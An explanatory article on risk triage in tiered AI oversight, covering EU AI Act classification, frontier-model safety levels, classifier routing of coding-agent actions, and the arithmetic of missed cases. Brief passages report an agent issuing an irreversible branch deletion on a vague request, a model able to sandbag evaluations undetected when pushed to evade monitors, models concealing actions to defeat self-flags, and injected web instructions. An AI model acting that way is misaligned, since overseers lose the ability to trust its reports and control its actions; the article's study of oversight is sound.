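# Risk triage in tiered AI oversight: how cases are sorted for review and what happens when the sorting is wrong

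## Tiers, triage and review in AI oversight

Risk triage sorts cases by the harm they could do, so that scarce reviewers can spend their time on the most dangerous ones. In AI oversight, a case may be a product on sale, the large model it runs on, or a single action that an AI system takes on someone's computer. The *triage step* first assigns each case to a *tier*, a risk category that carries a fixed set of duties, safeguards or reviews. Cases in an upper tier get tests, paperwork and an expert's attention, while those at the bottom usually get nothing further, so a dangerous case placed there may never reach anyone able to recognise it.

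Hospitals sort patients in much the same way. When an emergency department has more patients than beds and staff, a nurse assesses patients as they arrive and decides who can wait. More than 70% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that the nurse applies using vital signs and judgement. Researchers can check these decisions against what later happened to the patients, which is rarely as easy with AI. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) did this for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California, and its results are a useful comparison for the AI cases.

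### Why oversight has tiers

Legislators use tiers to keep regulation proportionate to risk. Recital 26 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls for rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". Requirements cost money to meet and enforce, and most software does not warrant them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's tiers reflect both the harm a system could do to health, safety and fundamental rights and the burden that regulation would place on companies and authorities.

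When people review actions one by one, their attention is limited. An AI agent, a system that runs commands or edits files to complete a task, can ask its user for approval hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is little evidence that users are inattentive. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless,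 but that doesn't explain as well why the refusal rate was lower later in a session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how such fatigue affects a system that sends every action to a person. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard to judge, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including both those that skipped review and those the tired reviewer approved. As Turan points out, the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence from real people. Their reliability did fall as requests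 accumulated, but it started at 17%, far below the 100% assumed in Turan's simulation.

Selective review can also catch more than blanket review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in an artificial test environment for covert misbehaviour, in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15 percent over blanket oversight at the same low rate of false alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have independently adopted graded forms of human oversight, and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load for each reviewer and each tier. If the queue exceeded that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.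 There is a strong case for some kind of sorting, but it doesn't establish how well anyone can sort cases.

### What gets sorted, and by whom

Under the AI Act, the cases to be sorted are AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The *provider* normally does the sorting. This is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a bank that buys the software and uses it, which makes the bank a deployer. The Commission describes four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that require only disclosure, and a remainder with no new rules, which includes the vast majority of systems. Software for sorting CVs is on the high-risk list. From 2 December 2027, a provider will have to assess the software's risks, log its activity, document it in detail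 and arrange for human oversight before selling it, none of which is required for a spam filter. A system's tier depends on its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider states in its documents and marketing. Lawmakers wrote the categories, but the provider makes the initial decision about where its own product belongs. Under Article 6(3), it may even exempt a product on the high-risk list if it judges the risk small enough.

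A developer's safety policy sorts whole models, each with many possible uses. The policy sets *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards, and the tier of safeguards a model receives is its *safety level*. The developer runs the tests and interprets the results. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, which meant that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because of the higher tier, OpenAI paused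 internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

Automated routing works on the smallest unit, a single output or action, and has to decide in moments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which read-only actions and edits to files inside the user's own project proceed without review. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that allows or blocks the action. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning superseded parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode blocks an action like that because the request was vague, the deletion was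 irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies. The agent then looks for a safer route. Auto mode brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The acting model can also sort cases itself. A *self-flag* is a model's report that its output or planned action is high-stakes or needs review. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical system in which several language models act as nurse, physician and specialist. Each model returns a risk level, a confidence score and a yes-or-no recommendation on whether to send the case to a higher tier.

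### Errors and how to count them

*Under-classification* means putting a high-stakes case in too low a tier. A case is high-stakes if it belongs in an upper tier, wherever it ends up. *Over-classification* means putting a harmless case in too high a tier. Doctors call the equivalent errors in medicine undertriage and overtriage. An undertriaged patient may sit in the waiting room with sepsis, while an overtriaged patient takes up a bed and a doctor's time.

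Two rates measure how well a triage step works. *Sensitivity* is the share of high-stakes cases that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. When Anthropic ran its automated check on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the check missed 17%, a sensitivity of 83%. On 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%. Later reviewers have a *catch rate*, the share of high-stakes cases reaching them that they recognise. In the experiment with paid testers, the catch rate was a poor 13.6%. Where a system blocks only what its reviewers confirm, it stops a dangerous case only if triage flags the case and a reviewer then recognises it, so a low rate at either step limits how many dangerous cases the system can stop.

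A low overall rate of undertriage can hide a high miss rate among the most urgent cases. Sax and colleagues found undertriage in only 3.3% of visits, against 28.9% for overtriage. Yet sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%, so about a third of them were placed in too low a level. The 3.3% is small because it is a share of all visits, and few patients were critically ill.

All of these rates can be calculated only if somebody knows which cases are high-stakes. In a hospital, later treatment is a fair test, since a patient who needed a ventilator within an hour of arriving should have had top priority. There is often no such test for an AI agent's actions. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The pragmatic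 reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but part of the gap seems to come from differences in how much risk to accept, and more careful labelling would not remove that part.

### When triage is a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure defeats the whole system because nothing else does its job. A triage step is a single point of failure when a case wrongly sorted as low-risk has no other route to review and nobody can see that it was missed.

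Emergency departments mostly avoid both problems. A patient sent to wait may visibly get worse, and eventually sees a clinician. The treatment record then shows the mistake, which is how Sax and colleagues could count 176,131 undertriaged visits. But they had to leave out people who went home without seeing a clinician. The hospital did not get a second look at those patients and had no record of what they would have needed, so the researchers could not identify any who were gravely ill.

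Placing an AI product in too low a risk tier can make the mistake harder to detect. Suppose a provider wrongly treats its recruitment software as minimal-risk. The software then goes on sale without the scrutiny, logging and documentation that the high-risk tier requires, so outsiders lack much of the evidence they would need to question the classification. An authority, a complaint or a whistleblower may still bring the case to light, but only if someone first suspects a problem.

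Some automated systems do have a second route for catching wrongly sorted cases. Claude Code lets file edits within a project through unchecked, partly because version control keeps the earlier text and a developer can inspect the change or undo it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system for appeals against refusals of medical cover, which put five of eleven test cases in a tier that needs no review in advance. Those cases pass through a queue from which people sample 10%, so a wrongly sorted case has only about a one in ten chance of being caught. Over thousands of cases, though, even a small sample would show roughly how often the sorting goes wrong. Sampling is therefore better at revealing the error rate than at giving each wrongly sorted case a second route to review.

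A second route may also depend on the first decision. In Kim and colleagues' system, the lower tiers can escalate a case when they detect danger, so a bad initial placement need not be final. But the program selects its panel of models at the start, based on its first assessment of the case, and adds none later. If it selected no models for a higher tier, the lower tiers cannot escalate the case, whatever danger they detect.

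Removing only one of the two conditions helps less than it may seem to. If misses come to light later, an operator can improve the sorting for future cases, but that does little about the harm already done if the first miss wiped a production database. If a second route exists but nobody measures how many misses get past it, the operator cannot tell whether it catches most of them or hardly any.

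### Three causes of a wrong tier

A case can end up in too low a tier because of an honest mistake, because the sorter benefits from a low tier, or because a model fails to recognise or report what it is doing. The wrong tier looks the same from outside whatever the cause, but a fix for one cause may do nothing about another.

A hard case or an unclear rule is enough to cause an honest error. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Clearer criteria and better training can reduce honest errors, but Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this one by rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.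 Honest errors are also unevenly spread. Undertriage rates differed threefold between the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, although all of them used the same scale.

Better criteria do little about a sorter who knows the right tier but prefers another. Under the AI Act, duties grow with the tier, so providers have a reason to choose a low one, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers choose how to measure risk. Nobody can test this on the Act yet because its duties for high-risk systems have not begun, but there is good evidence from pollution control. Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, studied chemical spills in Massachusetts, where the party responsible for a spill had to hire a licensed contractor to score its severity. A score above a set threshold put the site in Tier I, under closer state oversight.

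Scores bunched just below the Tier I cutoff. Marion and West estimate that Tier I would have held over 20% more sites without the bunching, and that 40% of scores within the range where a contractor could plausibly lower them were moved down into the lower tier. Contractors rarely used the part of the scoresheet that relied on their own judgement, except for sites that would otherwise have landed in Tier I. The sites that just escaped Tier I were also less likely to get a full clean-up. In 2014 the state stopped using the scores to set tiers, and the share of sites in the most lenient tier dropped substantially.

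The Massachusetts data suggest that, across many borderline cases, a sorter's interest will affect how some are sorted, and that discretion makes this easier. An incentive doesn't prove bad faith in any particular case. OpenAI put Astra in the Critical tier even though it had strong commercial reasons not to.

The remaining cause lies in the model. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a disposable test copy and so see nothing to flag. Hostile instructions hidden in a web page may have redirected it. Or it may conceal what it is doing, which would defeat a self-flag and could also mislead the developer about the model's safety level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. Astra was acting under instruction in that case, and OpenAI's other tests found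 that it respected safety restrictions more than its predecessor did. Still, a triage step that relies on a model's own account will repeat the model's errors and omissions. Anthropic's classifier avoids some of this by reading the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence what it approves.

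## How triage errors limit the rest of the system

When a case is put in the wrong tier, whatever the cause, the effect on the rest of the system can be calculated from a few numbers with simple arithmetic.

### The sensitivity ceiling

Where a system blocks only what its reviewers confirm, the share of high-stakes cases that it catches is the product of two rates:

*share caught = sensitivity × catch rate*

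The catch rate can't exceed 100%, so the share caught can't exceed the sensitivity, even with perfect reviewers. The formula holds even if the same cases are hard for both triage and reviewers, because the catch rate counts only cases that triage has flagged. The catch rate has to be measured on those cases, because if triage flags mostly the obvious ones, reviewers will do better on them than on a random sample of dangerous cases.

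A hypothetical service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, 100 of them high-stakes. Its triage step has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its reviewers catch 95% of the high-stakes cases they see. Triage flags 90 of the 100 high-stakes outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive 10,089 cases a day, under 1% of them high-stakes. On average, they recognise 85.5 of the 90 high-stakes cases, so the system misses 14.5 of the original 100, including 10 that never reach a reviewer.

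Better training or tools for the reviewers could catch at most 4.5 more cases a day. But triage isn't always the weaker step. Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6%. With reviewers like that, the same service would catch about 12 cases a day, and perfect triage would add barely one more. Raising the lower of the two rates by a percentage point always catches more cases than raising the higher one by the same amount.

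A *cascade* loses more dangerous cases as stages are added, because each check receives only what the previous one flagged. If three stages each pass on 90% of the dangerous cases they receive, only about 73% get through all three. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a cascade in which a cheap screening model decides which pieces of work a more expensive language model should review again. Errors that the screen releases never reach that second review, so the paper calls for measuring the screen's detection and false-escalation rates alongside the quality of the finished work.

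Sensitivity has almost no effect on the reviewers' workload in the example, because 99% of their queue is false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the queue to about 5,090 cases while keeping every correctly flagged case.

### When a review is worth its cost

Many triage steps give each case a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which cases go to review. Lowering the cut-off raises both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The best cut-off depends on the resources reviews use and the harm missed cases cause.

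Let *p* be the probability that a case is high-stakes, *k* the cost of a review, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss from a miss. Letting the case through costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *k*, plus *p*(1 − *c*)*L* for the chance that the reviewer fails to recognise it. Review is cheaper when *k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p > k/(cL)*

With *k* = $5, *c* = 0.95 and *L* = $100,000, the threshold is about 0.005%, or one chance in 19,000. Reviewing 19,000 cases at exactly that level of risk would cost $95,000. On average, one of those cases would be high-stakes, and reviewers would recognise it 95% of the time, so the expected saving would also be $95,000.

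In the example, a flagged output has a 0.89% chance of being high-stakes, so a $5 review saves about $847 on average. An unflagged output has about a 0.001% chance, so reviewing it would save less than a dollar. At these prices, unflagged outputs are not worth reviewing, even though ten of them each day are dangerous. That conclusion depends heavily on *L*, which is likely to be the number an operator knows least about. If a miss cost more than about $520,000, every output would be worth reviewing, provided that reviewers were available and kept their catch rate.

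The rule is a version of the model that *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls the standard cost-loss model, which assumes a perfect reviewer and so has a threshold of *k/L*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes that every reviewed item has the same chance of error after review, regardless of its chance before. If the chance after review is higher, even a free review makes matters worse. When the original chance is one in 19,000, a reviewer who occasionally blocks or spoils harmless work could easily do more harm than good. An operator can allow for this by adding the expected harm from such mistakes to *k*.

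A single threshold also can't suit every case. If a miss could cost $10 million, review is worthwhile even when the chance of one is 1 in 1.9 million, while a $1,000 loss justifies review only above about 0.5%. The scores have to be accurate at these low probabilities too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language-model agents should hand a decision to a person, proves that expected cost rises as the agent's estimates move further from the true probabilities. Testing whether a score of 0.005% is right would take tens of thousands of correctly labelled cases, which few operators are likely to have.

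So far the rule assumes that the operator can always buy another review for $5. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that with a fixed team, the best policy is instead to review the cases with the largest expected savings until the team runs out of time. The team's capacity then sets the threshold. Suppose the team can review only 5,000 of the 10,089 flagged outputs. If the scores can't separate one flagged case from another, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, and the team will see about 45 of the 90 high-stakes cases and catch 42. With good scores, it would miss fewer. If the threshold ended up at 0.5%, the operator would be treating each review as if it cost $475.

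A long queue has a similar effect. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a team that checks AI drafts, where time spent on one draft delays all the work behind it. Their threshold has the same form as the one above, but it rises with congestion because each review then delays more work. In one worked example, making risky drafts more common while holding everything else fixed raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of error go unchecked. The figures depend on the parameters they chose, and they did not study a real team. But nobody in the model is tired or careless, so hiring reviewers who are more conscientious would not remove the effect.

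### Two checks instead of one

An operator who can't improve a triage check may be able to add a second one. Suppose the second check also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that the two err independently. If both must flag a case before it goes to review, sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one flag is enough, triage misses a case only when both checks miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time, so sensitivity rises to 99%.

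| Arrangement | High-stakes outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Reviews per day | High-stakes outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 85.5 |
| Both must flag | 81 | 100 | 181 | 77.0 |
| Either is enough | 99 | 19,898 | 19,997 | 94.1 |

Requiring both flags loses 8.5 catches a day, worth $850,000 with *L* at $100,000, and avoids reviews that would have cost about $50,000. It appeals to operators with few reviewers because it removes 98% of the work. Accepting either flag roughly doubles the workload but is still well worth it at these prices.

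Independence is a generous assumption, because two checks may well find the same cases hard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checks fail together. If their error rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the joint failure rate is:

*m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))*

If two checks each miss 10% of high-stakes cases, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*, the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.26, the pair misses 3.3% of high-stakes cases, more than three times as many as independent checks would, for a combined sensitivity of 96.7%. At a correlation of 1, the pair misses 10%, the same as one check alone.

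Using models from different developers may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether simple factual claims were true. In their main comparison, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered more. Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answer also reduced shared errors, but only because the readings were more accurate, and their errors were no more independent. Making the second check more accurate therefore probably helps more than just using a different model.

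Other studies also find strong overlap, though their measures don't translate directly into missed cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If misses in triage were correlated at 0.77, a second check would raise sensitivity only from 90% to about 92%. The overlap may be growing, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found more of it among more accurate models.

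### Measured triage in emergency medicine

The triage step in the example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, is much better than the one Sax and colleagues measured in Californian emergency departments. Five physicians and three nurses agreed on which treatments indicated critical illness, and a program then applied their definitions to the patients' records. In a test on 200 visits, the program's results matched the clinicians' 96% of the time.

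The triage nurses identified 66% of critically ill patients but also wrongly flagged 16.6% of the other patients. They placed about 18% of all patients in the top two levels, and most of those patients did not need critical treatment. The nurses used version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index, which has since been replaced by version 5, and these results may not hold for the new version.

The average also hides higher error rates for some patients. After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that the risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 30% higher for people taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. An AI triage step with a respectable average could likewise miss some kinds of cases more often than others, and better reviewers would not help with the cases it missed.

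The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping undertriage of trauma patients below 5% and overtriage to no more than 25–35%, according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* reports that the 2006 limits were looser, at 5–10% and 30–50%. Studies of ambulance triage usually count undertriage as a share of severely injured patients, so by that measure a 5% limit means a sensitivity of 95%. The nurses in Sax and colleagues' study had a far lower sensitivity, even though they undertriaged only 3.3% of all visits.

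The surgeons accept more overtriage because undertriage can lead to deaths. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study in which the death rate was 30% among patients who met the criteria for a full trauma team but didn't get one, compared with 21% among correctly triaged patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways. No undertriaged patient died in the German data that the paper analyses.

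Few trauma systems seem to stay within both limits. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which undertriage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and overtriage from 19% to 79%. It also cites a sensitivity of 85.8% and a false-alarm rate of about 31% for the US guidelines for ambulance crews. At the Swiss trauma centre in *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria*, undertriage was 20% and overtriage 76%. If staff had applied the alarm criteria as written, undertriage would have been 4.6%, within the surgeons' limit, but overtriage would have been about 87%.

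An AI operator could usefully set both limits in advance too, with the tighter one on misses. The trauma numbers don't transfer, because severe injuries are far more common among trauma patients than high-stakes outputs are in the AI example. To keep harmless cases to 35% of the reviewers' queue in the example, triage would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%.

### Why not review everything?

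An operator could remove the ceiling that triage sets by reviewing every output. The service in the example would then catch 95 high-stakes outputs a day instead of 85.5, if reviewers kept the same catch rate. They would probably catch fewer, because high-stakes cases would fall from one in 112 of what they see to one in 10,000, and people searching for rare things tend to miss more of them. At a minute per case, reviewing everything would also take about 2,080 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, compared with 21 under triage. The expense might still be justified if a miss did enough harm.

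In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). When targets are rare, searchers give up sooner and become more reluctant to report anything doubtful.

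Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept the share of scans with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and had no patients at stake. Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers.

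People miss even rarer targets more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport baggage screening. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These percentages are for particular kinds of contraband, and players looking for a very rare kind were also finding more common kinds.

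Given these results, the 95% catch rate in the example looks optimistic even after triage, because reviewers' queues would contain about the same share of targets as the radiologists' did. If reviewers caught 70%, as the radiologists did, the service would catch 63 high-stakes outputs a day. Reviewing everything would catch more only if reviewers still caught over 63% of targets when just one output in 10,000 was a target. If their catch rate fell to 27%, as in the phone game, the service would catch 27 a day, and reviewers would have about a hundred times as much work.

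All of this evidence comes from people searching images, and reading an agent's commands may be different. Still, the available evidence on people overseeing coding agents is consistent with these findings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some participants checked later tasks more carefully after seeing or hearing of a failure, but the effect appeared to be short-lived. Reviewers who see one dangerous case in 10,000 would seldom get such a reminder.

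The effect is hard to remove. Making people wait before answering doesn't eliminate it, and neither does showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) planted 50 searches with a known target among 250 real ones and told participants afterwards where the known target was. Participants missed fewer of the real targets, but mainly those that resembled the planted ones. Planted cases might therefore help AI reviewers catch familiar dangers but do little to help them catch new kinds.

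A language model doesn't get bored, so an operator could have one check everything instead of human reviewers. An automated triage step already does this, and the model's sensitivity then limits the share of problem cases the whole system can catch.

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening compared sorted review with uniform review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either the standard two readings or an AI-supported process. The AI-supported process found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with no significant increase in false positives and 44.2% less reading work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and all the others to one. It also gave the radiologists advice on the scans,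 so the improvement can't be attributed to sorting alone. A radiologist still read every scan in the lower tier, so a cancer that the software had scored too low could still be found.

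## How a provider classifies a system under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the triage step is a series of legal questions that a provider answers about its own product before selling it. Is the product an AI system? Does the Act ban it? Is it a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device? Is its intended purpose on the list of high-risk uses? If so, does it qualify for an exemption? Most of the answers depend on what the provider says the product is for and what it does, and few depend on how likely it is to cause harm.

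The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to answer these questions, with worked examples. The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission released this draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, although Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* gives no formal timeline. Mayer Brown (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 30 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

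Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to explain why.

### Scope and bans

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that files job applications by the vacancy number each applicant typed in is therefore probably outside the Act, while one that reads a CV to work out which vacancy it belongs to is probably covered.

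The provider then checks the product against nine banned practices, which include social scoring and scraping the internet for images to build facial recognition databases. Some bans apply only in certain settings. Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission treats those exceptions, and emotion recognition intended for other settings, as high-risk, which means they are legal if they meet certain conditions.

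The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, applies the ban even when the provider states a different purpose, if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. The provider's stated purpose matters more in the high-risk tier.

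### Safety components of regulated products

An AI system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), concerns products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

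In 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because, as they explain in a recital, the old definition was unclear and could cover more systems than the risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) still covers a system if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a product does not count if it needs outside assessment only for risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

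A lift might have two AI features. One predicts demand to shorten waiting times, so Article 6(1a) would normally exclude it. The other keeps the doors open when it detects someone in the doorway, which is a safety function. If a fault in the waiting-time feature could set the lift moving with its doors open, that feature would also be a safety component, whatever its maker intended it for. Article 6(1b) is therefore harder to avoid through careful wording than the rest of the definition, but someone still has to notice that the fault is possible.

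The same amendments largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of high-risk uses

Article 6(2) covers systems that can do serious harm without being part of a regulated product. Annex III lists their uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a specific entry.

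The entries can be narrow. The list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. The European Commission also reads it as excluding software that checks an owner who is personally backing their company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A system that finds a suspect by comparing faces with a database can be high-risk, but one that follows a person by their red scarf does not count as biometric.

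The provider has to settle the intended purpose before the system goes on sale. The European Commission warns that banning high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This matters most for general-purpose assistants, which could screen CVs or mark exams as easily as they draft emails.

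A classification that was correct at the time of sale can also become wrong if the buyer changes what the system is used for. For example, if an employer turns an assistant that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking job applicants, the employer may take on the provider's duties for the system under Article 25.

A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission points out that human oversight is one of the duties of the high-risk tier, so a provider can't cite it to avoid that tier. The person's role matters only as evidence of what the system does, which becomes important when the provider seeks an exemption.

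### The four conditions of the filter

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list from high-risk classification if it meets any one of four conditions. The conditions describe limited tasks, and a system that does only these is not usually expected to have a material influence on a decision. The exemption does not apply to products and safety components under Article 6(1).

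One condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as reformatting data or putting documents into fixed categories. In the European Commission's example, a visa office's tool could meet this condition if it scans files, makes the text searchable, sorts documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It would not meet the condition if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", because deciding which evidence is useful is part of judging the application.

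A system can also avoid the high-risk classification if it improves the result of work that a person has already finished. Software that flags contradictions in a completed report or links each conclusion to its evidence could qualify. A tool that checks someone's plan and replaces it with a substantially different one would not. The European Commission adds that the improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. This limit is strict for tools that find mistakes, since correcting a serious mistake often changes the outcome. Flagging a mistake seems acceptable as long as a person decides what to do about it.

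The condition on decision-making patterns allows a system to look for inconsistencies in decisions that people have already made. For example, a benefits office could use software to compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, and staff could then review any that stood out. The system would not meet the condition if it inferred criteria from the old decisions and used them to propose a new assessment. The European Commission expects the human review to be thorough, so the software has to give details of each discrepancy it flags.

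The remaining condition covers tasks that prepare for an assessment. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines could meet it, because the tool offers general information and does not analyse the applicant's case. A tool that recommends whether to grant the benefit would not. A preparatory task must come before the assessment starts, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. Some tools, such as one that indexes files before anyone reads them, may meet both conditions.

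### No separate test of risk

In paragraph 88 of the draft, the European Commission says that providers must read the filter's conditions narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it also says that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, or any risk, so a system that meets one condition can be exempt even though some risks remain.

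In one of the Commission's examples, a system that detects incomplete visa forms and starts the process of returning them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. But if the system wrongly flags a complete form, the applicant could miss a deadline. The filter doesn't measure how often such errors happen or how much they would matter.

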